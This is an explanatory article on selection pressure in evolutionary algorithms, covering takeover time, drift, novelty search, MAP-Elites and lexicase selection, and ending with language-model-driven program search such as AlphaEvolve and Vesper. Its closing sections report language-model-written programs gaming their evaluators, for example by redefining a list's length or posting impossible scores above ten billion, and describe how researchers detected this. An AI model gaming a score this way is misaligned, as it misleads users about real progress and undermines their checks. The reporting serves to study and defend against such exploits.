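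Truncation selection is slightly faster. If the best μ of λ candidates survive, each leaves λ/μ copies. The course slides *Evolutionary Computing* give the takeover time as ln λ / ln(λ/μ). The table compares the schemes for a population of 1,000.

| Scheme | Growth in copies of the best, at the start | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Tournaments of 2 | ×2 | 13 |
| Best half survives | ×2 | 10 |
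| Tournaments of 10 | ×10 | 4 |
| Best tenth survives | ×10 | 3 |
| Proportional, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | ×2 | about 6,900 |

The last figure comes from Goldberg and Deb's formula for proportional selection, n ln n − 1. The figure is so large because the best candidate's score is only a thousandth higher than the runner-up's, so proportional selection gives them nearly equal chances of being selected. The low scorers disappear much sooner, so the population narrows long before it becomes uniform.

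The rule for removing candidates also adds to the strength of selection. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, a program that creates one child at a time and deletes the worst candidate for each one. Even if Genitor chose parents without regard to score, copies of the best candidate would multiply by about 2.7 per generation. With a strong preference for high-scoring parents, the factor rises to 7.4. Goldberg and Deb suspected that this fast growth was why Genitor's designer used large populations and several populations at once.

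### What a uniform population cannot do

Crossover only rearranges differences between parents, so two identical parents produce children identical to themselves. Long before the whole population is uniform, there are positions crossover can't change because all candidates carry the same symbol there. If that symbol is wrong, only mutation can correct it.

A wrong symbol can easily spread through the population. Suppose a string's score is a sum of contributions from its symbols, some large and some small. In the early generations, differences in the large contributions decide nearly every tournament. A string with the right major symbols will win even if some of its minor symbols are wrong, and its copies carry the wrong symbols along with the right ones. Goldberg and Deb point out that this can happen even on problems this simple, where each symbol affects the score independently and the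 score contains no error.

Mutation fixes a single wrong symbol fairly quickly, but if several symbols improve the score only when all of them are correct, the expected wait grows exponentially with their number. If mutation corrects any given symbol in one child out of 100, it corrects three given symbols at once in one out of a million. Goldberg and Deb therefore treat takeover time as a rough guide to how long a genetic algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring. They warn that takeover time does not predict when the algorithm will find the best solution, because a real search has to assemble that solution first.

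### Losing variety by chance

*Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) measures how long genetic drift takes to make a population uniform when every string has a score of 100 and there is no crossover or mutation. Under ordinary proportional selection, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations, about twice the population size in each case.

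By that rule, a population of 1,000 candidates would drift to uniformity in about 2,000 generations, while tournaments of 2 would fill it with copies of the best candidate in 13 generations. Drift is therefore a minor cause of uniformity when the scores differ clearly. It matters more when many candidates tie, and at positions in the string that have little or no effect on the score.

Programmers can reduce drift without changing the strength of selection. Ordinary proportional selection makes a separate random draw for each parent. Stochastic universal sampling makes one random draw for the whole generation and then picks parents at evenly spaced points. When scores are equal, this gives every candidate exactly one copy, and in the experiments of Gulayeva and colleagues no population became uniform within the limit of 100,000 generations. Tournament selection also drifts less if the program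 deals the entrants from shuffled copies of the population, so that each candidate enters equally often. With tournaments of 2, a population of 100 then took 396 generations on average to become uniform, compared with 175 under ordinary proportional selection with strings of the same length.

### Favouring rare scores

Low-scoring candidates disappear under all the schemes described so far, even when they are the only route to better ones. Fitness uniform selection is meant to keep them. It picks a random number between the lowest and highest scores in the population and chooses the candidate whose score is nearest. If 50 candidates share one score and 100 share another, each of the 50 is twice as likely to become a parent as each of the 100. The best candidates still get many chances to reproduce at first, because they are usually rare.

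In *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*, Legg, Hutter and Kumar compared this scheme with tournaments of size 2, 5 and 15. They kept the rest of the algorithm the same and used populations of at least 1,000.

| Problem | How fitness uniform selection did |
|---|---|
| A deceptive square | Far faster than tournaments of 2 and 5; tournaments of 15 took too long to test |
| 100 random functions of four variables | Typically about 10 times faster than tournaments of 2, level with tournaments of 5 |
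| Shortest tour of 20 cities, random distances | Better than tournaments of 2 and 15, close to tournaments of 5 |
| Shortest tour, real city locations | Better than tournaments of 2, finished level with tournaments of 5 and 15 |
| Set covering (choosing the cheapest columns of a table that together cover every row) | Too slow on one problem, stuck far from the best solution on an easy one |
| Satisfiability (making as many logical clauses true as possible) | Slightly worse than tournaments |

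The deceptive square is a test problem designed to make ordinary selection fail. Each candidate is a point in the square, and most points score 3. Points in a narrow vertical strip score 1 and points in a narrow horizontal strip score 2, but points in the small area where the strips cross score 4. Each mutation changes only one coordinate, so a point outside both strips can reach the crossing only by first moving into a strip, where its score is lower. Tournaments keep removing the candidates in the strips, which are one mutation from the crossing. Tournaments of 2 did slightly worse than random search, and tournaments of 5 were about 20 times slower than random search. When the strips are half as wide, tournaments of 2 need about four times as long to find the crossing, while fitness uniform selection needs only about twice as long.

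On the other problems, how well fitness uniform selection compared with tournament selection depended on the tournament size. With random distances between cities, tournaments of 2 converged too slowly and tournaments of 15 got stuck, so 5 was about right. On the easy set-covering problem, tournaments of 15 found the best solution in four generations. A programmer facing a new problem does not know which size will suit it. Fitness uniform selection has no such setting to tune, which was an advantage on the random functions and the tours.

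The failures of fitness uniform selection had an unexpected cause: selection in favour of the highest scorers weakened as they became common. Legg and colleagues describe a population of 10,000 with scores between 50 and 70, to which the search adds one candidate with a score of 73. Fitness uniform selection picks this candidate 8.3% of the time, while a tournament of 15 includes it only 0.15% of the time. Under fitness uniform selection, the candidate's descendants soon fill the highest score levels. The highest scorers are then no longer rare, so the method favours them only very weakly.

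On the satisfiability problems, Legg and colleagues counted how many symbols differed between candidates. The population as a whole stayed much more varied than under tournaments, but its best tenth was generally less varied. The scheme had preserved plenty of poor candidates and few alternatives among the good ones. It uses the score as a substitute for similarity, so it does nothing to protect two different candidates that happen to score the same. (Novelty search instead compares what candidates do.)

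### Grids and islands

A programmer can also slow takeover by restricting which candidates compete with each other. In a cellular genetic algorithm, each candidate occupies a cell of a grid whose opposite edges join, and it mates and competes only with its neighbours. Copies of a good candidate can therefore spread only from neighbour to neighbour. *Centric selection* (2011) cites a finding by the computer scientist Martina Gorges-Schleuter that the number of copies grows with the square of time on a grid, but only in proportion to time on a ring.

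If 400 candidates all mix freely, tournaments of 2 let copies of the best one take over in about 11 generations. On a 20-by-20 grid where copies can move only to the four adjacent cells, takeover needs at least 20 generations, since the farthest cell is 20 steps away. On a ring of 400 cells, it needs at least 200. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) notes that narrow grids give weaker selection. But a population of a given size fits only a few grid shapes, so changing the shape gives only coarse control over selection strength.

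An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. *From cells to islands* (Simoncini, Collard and colleagues, 2008) shows how to move gradually from a grid to islands by making each cell more likely to take mates from above and below than from left and right. As this bias grows, each column behaves more like an island, until at the extreme the columns exchange no candidates.

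They tested this on a standard problem, placing 30 facilities at 30 sites so that heavy traffic travels short distances. The ordinary grid gave the worst average result. After 800 generations its diversity was close to zero, and crossover could produce new candidates only along the borders between patches of identical ones. Fully separate columns kept their diversity, but crossover could not combine improvements found in different columns. The best setting allowed a little exchange between columns, with about 74% of choices going to vertical neighbours, 6% to horizontal ones and 20% to the cell's own occupant.

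A second set of experiments in *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms* (Simoncini, Collard and colleagues, 2008) compared the vertical preference with a cruder way of weakening selection, in which the worse of two candidates wins the tournament with a set probability. Both methods worked best at an intermediate strength. The table shows the takeover times at those settings on the 20-by-20 grid.

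| Facilities to place | Takeover with vertical preference | Takeover with weakened tournaments | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66 generations | 80 generations | Weakened tournaments |
| 40 | 75 generations | 70 generations | Vertical preference |
| 49 | 66 generations | 70 generations | Vertical preference |

These takeovers take six or seven times as long as in a freely mixing population with tournaments of 2. In the best weakened tournaments, the worse candidate won 80% to 85% of the time. That would normally make the population steadily worse, but a separate rule kept any candidate on the grid if it was fitter than its offspring, so the population could not lose its best solutions.

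The differences in the final results were statistically significant but small, at most 0.14%. The two methods also performed best at different takeover times, and neither takeover time nor overall diversity explained which setting was best. Simoncini and colleagues concluded that the route good candidates take across the grid matters as well as the speed at which they spread. A programmer therefore has to find the right takeover time by trial.

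Grids and islands also help only if crossover can combine what the separate groups find. Goldberg and Deb objected that one can always write a problem's solutions in a form that makes it hard for crossover to cut out and join the right pieces. Separate populations would then find different partial solutions but fail to combine them.

### When stronger selection slows progress

In the cases so far, strong selection did harm by trapping the search in a poor solution. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) shows that strong selection can slow progress even when there is no trap and improvement can continue forever. In the paper's model, a noisy score and many generations are enough to produce this effect.

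Each candidate's true quality is a single number. A child inherits its parent's quality plus a random mutation that is equally likely to raise or lower it, and its score is its quality plus fresh noise. In every generation, the K highest-scoring of the N candidates reproduce, and each leaves N/K children. Talyigás and colleagues write K as N^γ, so a smaller γ means stronger selection. With N = 100,000, as in their main simulations, γ = 0.8 keeps 10,000 candidates, γ = 0.5 keeps 316 and γ = 0.2 keeps 10.

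In these simulations, average quality rose at a steady rate. Stronger selection increased this rate up to a critical point and then reduced it. For very large populations, Talyigás and colleagues derived the critical value of γ as a function of the ratio of noise to mutation. If the noise is a whole number k times as large as the mutations, their formula simplifies to

critical γ = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

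| Size of noise relative to mutations | Critical γ | Best number to keep out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.33 | 46 |
| 3 times | 0.50 | 316 |
| 5 times | 0.67 | about 2,200 |
| 10 times | 0.82 | about 12,300 |

If the noise is smaller than the mutations, the critical value is zero and selection can never be too strong in this sense. The noisier the score, the more candidates should survive. With noise three times as large as the mutations, the rate of progress is proportional to 1 − γ above the critical value and to γ below it. Keeping the best 32 of 100,000 candidates would then give the same rate as keeping the best 3,162, and three fifths of the rate from keeping the best 316.

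### Why the luckiest displace the fittest

To see what goes wrong, suppose one child has a quality of 10 and the other 100,000 have a quality of 0. As in the model's mathematical analysis, the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and produces extreme values more often than a bell curve does. The noise exceeds any positive value y with probability ½e^(−y/3).

| Number kept | Score needed | Best child's chance of surviving | Children it leaves if it survives |
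|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 91% | 10 |
| 316 | 15.2 | 9% | 316 |
| 10 | 25.6 | 0.3% | 10,000 |

When 10,000 children survive, the best child is among them unless its score is unlucky. When only 10 survive, the cut-off is far above the best child's true quality, so it needs a very lucky score to survive. Each ordinary child needs even more luck, but there are 100,000 of them, so about ten will score high enough.

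The best child's expected number of offspring is no lower under the strongest selection. It is 28 when 10 candidates survive, 28 when 316 survive and 9 when 10,000 survive. But when only 10 survive, the best child has a 0.3% chance of having 10,000 children and a 99.7% chance of having none, and a lineage that dies out cannot accumulate further improvements. The expected result of the next generation doesn't reflect this loss. In the one-round calculation with bell curves, a higher cut-off always raised the survivors' average quality. Talyigás and colleagues found the same slowdown in simulations with bell-curve mutations and noise. The two results are compatible because the slowdown appears only over many generations, as the loss of rare, excellent candidates leaves later generations with fewer improvements to build on.

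As the model's population grows toward infinity, the chance that the best child survives falls to zero if γ is below its critical value and rises to one if γ is above it. Talyigás and colleagues call these regimes "selection of the luckiest" and "selection of the fittest". Noise slows progress only in the luckiest regime. In the fittest regime, the rate of progress depends only on γ, so a more accurate score would not speed up progress in a sufficiently large population. A programmer who selects too strongly can therefore either score the candidates more accurately or keep more of them.

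Robertson's limits for breeding concern a different drawback of keeping few parents, which is that the existing variation runs out. Here mutation keeps supplying new variation, so keeping few parents slows progress but never stops it.

### Ancestry and diversity

Talyigás and colleagues measured diversity by picking pairs of candidates at random and counting the generations back to their most recent common ancestor. The fewer the generations, the less time the two lines have had to diverge.

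In the luckiest regime, all candidates descend from the few best survivors of a few generations earlier. An approximation based on a closely related model puts the common ancestor of two random candidates about k generations back on average, where k is again the ratio of noise to mutation. If the noise is three times as large as the mutations, that is about three generations, and a larger population hardly changes it. In the fittest regime, the ancestors come from a broader group of good but not exceptional candidates, and the distance to a common ancestor grows with the logarithm of the population size. This is still far less diversity than under drift alone, where the time to uniformity grows in proportion to the population size.

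In this model, if the selector keeps the same number of candidates but gradually reduces the measurement noise, diversity falls to a minimum near the critical point and then rises. It falls in the luckiest regime because a smaller group of top candidates produces all the descendants, and it rises in the fittest regime because the lines of a wider range of candidates survive.

Working algorithms also have very unequal ancestry. In *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Whitacre (2007) measured a candidate's influence by the largest number of its descendants alive in any one generation. Most candidates had almost no influence, and few had even a moderate amount. Unequal ancestry therefore does not by itself show that selection is too strong.

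### How far the model applies

In many ordinary settings, selection is far from strong enough to favor mainly lucky candidates. Keeping the best fifth of 100,000 candidates gives a γ of 0.86, which would be too strong only if the noise were more than about 13 times as large as the mutations. The risk is greater when a programmer keeps a few candidates from a very large batch and the score is unreliable.

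These numbers are rough guides, because the formulas describe an infinitely large population, and real populations approach that limit extremely slowly as their size increases. The simulations confirm the rise and fall in the rate of progress, but not the exact values. The main model also leaves out crossover, although a version with sexual reproduction shows the same two regimes. Talyigás and colleagues suggest testing the prediction on microbes by ranking them in a swimming challenge and varying the fraction allowed to reproduce.

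Two simplifications in the model matter more for searches on a fixed score. First, each candidate has one inherited trait, which can increase without limit, so the model has no local optima and no trade-offs between useful traits. Second, all the error in the score is fresh noise, so the score cannot drift away from quality over the generations. Keeping more candidates would not remove an error that children inherit.

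## A maze in which following the score leads to a dead end

In the model of Talyigás and colleagues, strong selection slowed progress because luck determined which candidates scored highest. A score measured without error can also block a search. The standard example is a simulated maze in which the robots that finish closest to the goal are stuck in dead ends. Lehman and Stanley evolved robots for two such mazes in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Their longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), added variations that help explain the result.

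### An exact score that is a poor guide to parents

Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that work as a compass towards the goal. A small neural network turns the readings into commands to steer and move. The robot gets 400 time steps, and its score is 300 minus its final distance from the goal. It solves the maze if it stops within five units of the goal.

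A genetic algorithm called NEAT evolves the networks. It starts with very small ones, and mutations add nodes and connections. Each run has a population of 250 robots and tests at most 250,000 in total.

The simulator records exactly where each robot stopped, so the score contains no noise. It also ranks finished solutions correctly, since no robot can score higher than one at the goal. But the score is a poor way to choose parents. Suppose one robot has driven into a dead end with only a wall between it and the goal, while another has driven away from the goal and into the one corridor that leads around to it. Selection keeps the first robot because it has the higher score and removes the second, even though the second needs only a small change to get further along the route.

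Computer scientists call such a score deceptive. Lehman and Stanley use the word for any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time by following the score. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls, so the wearer must first push their fingers further in to get out. Because Lehman and Stanley define deception by the outcome of the search, a programmer usually discovers it only by running the search.

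### Rewarding robots for stopping somewhere new

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the distance to the goal when it chooses parents. It favours robots whose behaviour differs from what the search has already seen. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is simply the place where it stops. Its novelty is the average distance to the k nearest stopping places of other robots:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k

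Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest stopping place, and Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. If k were 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away would have a novelty of 2, and a robot alone in a corridor, with its nearest neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, would have a novelty of 25.

The algorithm works as follows.

1. Run a robot through the maze and record where it stops.
2. Compute its novelty relative to the current population and an archive of earlier stopping places.
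3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the stopping place to the archive.
4. Pick parents with high novelty, create a new robot from them and let it replace an existing one.
5. Repeat until a robot stops at the goal.

The threshold falls by 5% if 2,500 robots in a row add nothing to the archive, and rises by 20% if more than four of them add something.

Novelty is also a score, but it changes during the search. The first robot to enter a dead end gets a high score, and the score for stopping there falls as others follow. The archive keeps a record of the dead end, so it does not count as new if robots reach it again later.

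### Results in the two mazes

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times in each maze. As a check, they also ran a version that chose parents at random.

| Parents chosen by | Easier maze: solved | Average robots tried | Harder maze: solved | Average robots tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (solved runs) |
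| Chance | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

In the easier maze, selecting on the distance score was useful but slow. In the harder maze, where robots must first move to places with much lower scores, it was no better than choosing parents at random. Counting each failed run as 250,000 robots, selection on distance needed more than three million robots per solution there, while novelty search needed about 42,000.

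The networks and mutations were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference must come from the rule for choosing parents. Lehman and Stanley then varied what novelty search recorded and where it ran.

| Change in the harder maze | Result |
|---|---|
| Archive keeps only the latest 250 entries | 40 of 40 solved |
| Behaviour is 200 positions along the route | No significant slowdown |
| Behaviour is one of 16 squares on a coarse grid | About three times slower |
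| Behaviour is only the distance to the goal | 11 of 40 solved |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 solved |

When novelty search uses the distance to the goal as the behaviour, it works much like fitness uniform selection, which favours rare scores. It treats all robots equally far from the goal as the same, whether they are in a dead end or on the right route. The coarse grid also treats many robots as the same, but only ones that stopped near each other, so it loses much less useful information.

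With the outer walls gone, a robot could count as novel by driving in a slightly different direction into the empty space outside, without getting better at navigating the maze. Selection on distance also did poorly there, solving the maze in only 2 of 100 runs.

### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

Novelty search ignores the score, so it does not favor better versions of a solution it has already found. Quality-diversity algorithms use both novelty and the score to find a collection of candidates that behave differently from one another, each of which scores well compared with others that behave similarly.

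One of the best known is MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*). The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random candidates in the grid, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the candidate there and finds the cell that matches the child's behaviour. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the algorithm places the child there, replacing any occupant. Otherwise it discards the child.

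A small invented maze shows what this changes. The maze has six squares, each 10 metres wide, and the goal is in the middle of the upper right one. A wall separates the two rows except at the far left. Robots start in the lower middle, and their score is 30 minus their straight-line distance to the goal in metres. These are typical scores for robots that stop in each square:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
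|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | 10 | 20 | 30 (goal) |
| Lower row | 8 | 16 (start) | 24 (dead end) |

Each square is a cell of the MAP-Elites grid, and the search begins with one robot that barely moves.

| Step | Parent | Child stops in | Child's score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower middle (16) | Lower right | 20 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Lower middle (16) | Lower left | 8 | Fills an empty cell |
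| 3 | Lower right (20) | Lower right | 24 | Replaces the robot with 20 |
| 4 | Lower left (8) | Upper left | 10 | Fills an empty cell |
| 5 | Upper left (10) | Upper middle | 20 | Fills an empty cell |
| 6 | Upper middle (20) | Upper right | 30 | Reaches the goal |

An algorithm that keeps the two highest scorers would have dropped the robot that scored 8 as soon as it appeared. After step 3, it would hold robots that scored 20 and 24, both in the dead end. Small changes to their routes only bring them closer to the wall, and a mutation would have to replace the whole route at once to reach the goal. In MAP-Elites, the robot that scored 8 competes only with others that stop in the lower left. After step 3, it has a one-in-three chance of being the next parent, the same as the robot that scored 24. Copies of the dead-end robot cannot take over the population because each cell holds only one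 robot.

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists the three usual measures of such a collection. Coverage is the share of cells with an occupant, here 100%. It measures diversity only in the features that the user chose. The QD-score is the sum of all the occupants' scores, here 108, and maximum fitness is the best single score, here 30.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on a deceptive problem in which neural networks had to detect objects on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The algorithm sorted networks into a grid of 512 by 512 cells by their connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, it found better networks than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for correct answers. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four of the resulting networks and found lineages that had passed through many distant parts of the grid. The experiments were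 early and they planned to repeat them, but the ancestry is direct evidence that candidates of one kind can lead to good candidates of another.

### Splitting the score instead of measuring novelty

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) solved a modern version of the maze by splitting the score into many separate objectives and choosing parents by lexicase selection. They used no archive of novel behaviour and no grid to guide the search.

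To pick each parent, lexicase selection puts the objectives in a new random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first objective, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate remains or the objectives run out. If several candidates are still tied, it chooses among them at random. A candidate that is excellent on one objective can therefore become a parent even if its total score is poor.

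Boldi and colleagues divided the maze into 4, 16 or 64 regions. Each objective was the progress a robot made towards the goal within one region, so the objectives still added up to its total progress. In ten runs per method, selection on the total alone never overcame the deception. MAP-Elites and all the split versions did, and the split versions did so sooner. Splitting the score also helped on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites.

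Dividing the maze into regions gives the search information about location, which MAP-Elites also uses. The search can do without this information. Boldi and colleagues got competitive results in the deceptive maze when they divided each robot's progress by time instead of by region.

The six-square maze shows why this works and where it can fail. Suppose progress in the lower row is one objective and progress in the upper row is the other. The dead-end robot, with a score of 24, has gained 8 in the lower row and nothing in the upper row. A robot that has reached the upper left has lost about 6.5 in the lower row and gained about 0.6 in the upper row. Its total is much worse, but it wins whenever the upper row comes first, which is half of the time. The robot in the lower left, however, has lost 8 in the lower row and gained nothing in the upper row. It loses to the dead-end robot in either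 order, so lexicase selection would never choose it, even though it was the parent needed at step 4. With smaller regions, a robot would get credit as soon as it turned towards the opening. This may partly explain why more objectives worked better in the experiments.

*Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria, 2022) found this weakness more generally. It compared six selection methods on artificial problems whose candidates are lists of 100 numbers. Some of the problems had valleys, meaning that candidates had to pass through lower scores to reach higher ones. Lexicase selection did worse than random search on these problems, though it did moderately well on the others. Only fitness sharing, which makes similar candidates compete with each other, coped well with valleys, and it struggled on the other problems. Novelty search was also among the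 six and did not cope well with valleys, so its success in the maze does not carry over to every problem that has one.

### Too many ways to be different

Mouret and Clune note that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large. Jundt and Helmuth (2019) give a clear example in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, where they evolved small programs to solve beginner-level programming exercises. A program's behaviour was the list of its outputs on at least 100 test inputs. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 100 on five of the exercises.

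| Exercise | Tournament selection | Novelty search | Lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror Image | 45 | 72 | 87 |
| Replace Space With Newline | 15 | 0 | 58 |
| Vector Average | 14 | 0 | 43 |
| Last Index of Zero | 4 | 1 | 29 |
| Syllables | 2 | 0 | 24 |

Jundt and Helmuth tried novelty search on nine exercises, and it solved only two. It did best on Mirror Image, where each output can only be true or false. They write that when the outputs are numbers or strings, there are "too many ways to be novel without being good".

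In the maze, by contrast, recording 200 positions per robot did no harm. A robot can move only a short distance between two recordings. The walls also limit where it can go, so most combinations of 200 positions are impossible, whereas a program can print almost anything. Lehman and Stanley also point out that NEAT starts with small networks, so the search finds simple behaviours before chaotic ones. The harm probably depends on how many useless behaviours are easy to reach, which can't be judged from the number of recorded values.

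Diversity alone was a poor predictor of success. On the Syllables exercise, the share of programs with distinct behaviour never rose above about 40% under tournament selection but reached nearly 80% under lexicase selection. It was even higher under novelty search, which found no solutions.

Novelty was more useful when combined with the score. Jundt and Helmuth added the rarity of each output to the list of objectives for lexicase selection. With a limit of 300 generations, this did about as well as lexicase selection alone. With 1,000 generations, it did significantly better on five of the ten exercises and significantly worse on one. Lexicase selection found most of its solutions in the first 500 generations, while the combined method kept finding more after that.

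Where the score is a good guide, keeping many alternatives slows the search. On an open floor divided into 20 by 20 squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, a robot that always moves closer to the goal passes through at most 39 of the 400 squares. Novelty search does not favour those squares. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) describes a similar test, in which the score rises smoothly to a single best solution. Truncation and tournament selection do well on it because they favour the highest total. Lexicase selection has no explicit way to pick the candidates that are best overall.

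A programmer can also use the methods in turn. Lehman and Stanley suggest letting novelty search find a rough solution and then selecting on the score to refine it, or switching to novelty search when an ordinary search has converged.

### Learning which differences matter

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both depend on someone choosing a good measure of behaviour. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) tested three measures for MAP-Elites in a modern version of the maze. The search reached the goal within 200,000 evaluations using the robot's final position, and in about 900,000 using the average readings of its distance sensors. It failed to reach the goal using the share of time that the robot's bumpers touched a wall.

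The benefit can disappear if the descriptions of behaviour are meaningless. *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with a quality-diversity algorithm that had learned how candidates should compete. When random numbers replaced the descriptions of behaviour, the algorithm did about as well on robot control tasks as a plain genetic algorithm, and significantly worse than it did with real descriptions.

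Coiffard and colleagues therefore let a neural network learn the measure. They started from an existing method called AURORA, which records all of a robot's sensor readings during a trial and trains a network to compress them into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original readings. AURORA uses these numbers as its description of the robot's behaviour. As the search finds new kinds of robot, AURORA retrains the network and recalculates the description of every robot in the collection.

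Their version, AURORA-XCon, makes two changes. It trains the network to put robots with similar scores close together and robots with different scores far apart. It also causes periodic extinctions, which keep only the best robot and a random 5% of the rest of the collection. Early in a search, most robots are stuck in similar ways, so the network learns to make fine distinctions between failures. An extinction removes most of these old robots and lets the network learn from newer ones.

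Coiffard and colleagues ran each method 20 times on four tasks. The table gives the median of the best scores. In the first two tasks, the score increases with walking or running speed. In the mazes, the score is minus the distance to the goal, so zero means the robot reached it.

| Task | Genetic algorithm | Reinforcement learning (TD3) | MAP-Elites, hand-made measure | AURORA | AURORA-XCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
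| Two-legged walker | 1,345 | 3,275 | 3,809 | 2,532 | 5,115 |
| Running robot | 4,722 | 5,037 | 6,713 | 6,531 | 6,951 |
| Maze with four-legged robot | −15.8 | −15.9 | −3.8 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Simple maze | −12.1 | not run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first three tasks, MAP-Elites and both versions of AURORA also used estimates of which changes to a robot would raise its score. The genetic algorithm did not, so a lack of diversity doesn't explain all of its large deficit there. TD3 used such estimates and had far more training, but still got stuck in the four-legged robot's maze. No method used them in the simple maze, so the comparison there shows the effect of diversity more clearly.

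AURORA-XCon matched or beat the final score of MAP-Elites with the hand-made measure, by 34% on the walker, while plain AURORA scored lower than MAP-Elites on the first three tasks. In the simple maze, where a person can easily see that position is what matters, AURORA needed 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites with the hand-made measure, and AURORA-XCon needed three times as many.

Extinctions helped in the mazes but made little difference to walking and running. Grouping robots by score helped with walking and running but slowed the search in the simple maze. A likely reason is that a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right route can be equally far from the goal. Grouping by score places these robots close together, which makes it easier for one to displace the other.

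## Evolving programs with language models

Random mutation works poorly on ordinary computer code because a single wrong symbol can stop a program from running. A language model can rewrite a program to use a plausible new idea and still run. Several research groups therefore use language models to supply the variation in an evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is one of the best-known such systems.

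### The loop

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. For each problem, the user writes a description in plain language, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluator. It repeats four steps:

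1. Pick some high-scoring programs from the stored population.
2. Put their code into a prompt and ask a language model for an improved version.
3. Run the new program and score it with the evaluator.
4. Store the program with its score, so that it can become a parent in turn.

AlphaEvolve also uses islands and a MAP-Elites grid to keep its programs varied.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object instead of writing it down directly. Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. The evaluator runs each program for, say, 100 seconds and scores it by the best graph it finds. A call to the language model is slow and expensive, but the program it produces can search through millions of graphs with little computation. Each new program starts from the best graph so far, so selection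 can favour programs that explore broadly early in a run and programs that make fine adjustments later.

The score in such a problem can be exact, since counting edges involves no randomness. Any error then comes from a difference between what the evaluator checks and what the user wants. Running the evaluator again would not reveal the error, because it would repeat.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

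In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Programs often raised their scores without making progress on the problem. One program, for example, redefined the length of a list. A user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

The mathematicians learned to revise the evaluator between runs, keeping the score fixed within each one. They started with short runs, looked at pictures of the resulting objects, repaired the evaluator and started again. They committed to runs of several days only after these repairs. A language model also checked each evaluator for known weaknesses before the search began. This caught many common problems, but new exploits still appeared during the runs.

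Users sometimes have to make the score less faithful to their goal so that it can guide the search. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge in a set with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions didn't show whether a program was getting closer to using one fewer cut. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges would show this, but the mathematician warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that programs could pass through incomplete solutions without settling on them.

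### How one inflated score takes over

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested a similar system, Vesper, on the standard problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best packings reach about 2.636. Without checks for exploits, some programs scored more than ten billion.

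Vesper keeps five islands with at most five programs each. It takes 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and 30% from the rest. If it ranks programs within each island, the top fifth of a full island is a single program. An exploit that scores ten billion takes that place, and no valid program can displace it. The exploit then becomes the parent of 70% of the island's new programs, and the language model receives its code as the example to improve. After every 50 new programs, each island copies its best program to its neighbours in a ring, so two exchanges are enough to spread the exploit to all five islands.

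Selection by rank at least limits the exploit to 70% of the parents. If parents were chosen in proportion to their scores, a program scoring ten billion among others scoring near 2.6 would be chosen practically every time.

Vesper uses a second language model to read each program after scoring and exclude exploits from the pool of parents. This check flagged 7.8% of the programs written by gpt-5.2-codex in one setup and 16.6% in another, but none written by gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a cheaper and less capable model. The check may have missed some exploits, but gpt-5.1-codex-mini also produced no impossible scores in the runs without the check. An evaluator that works with one model may therefore fail with a more capable one.

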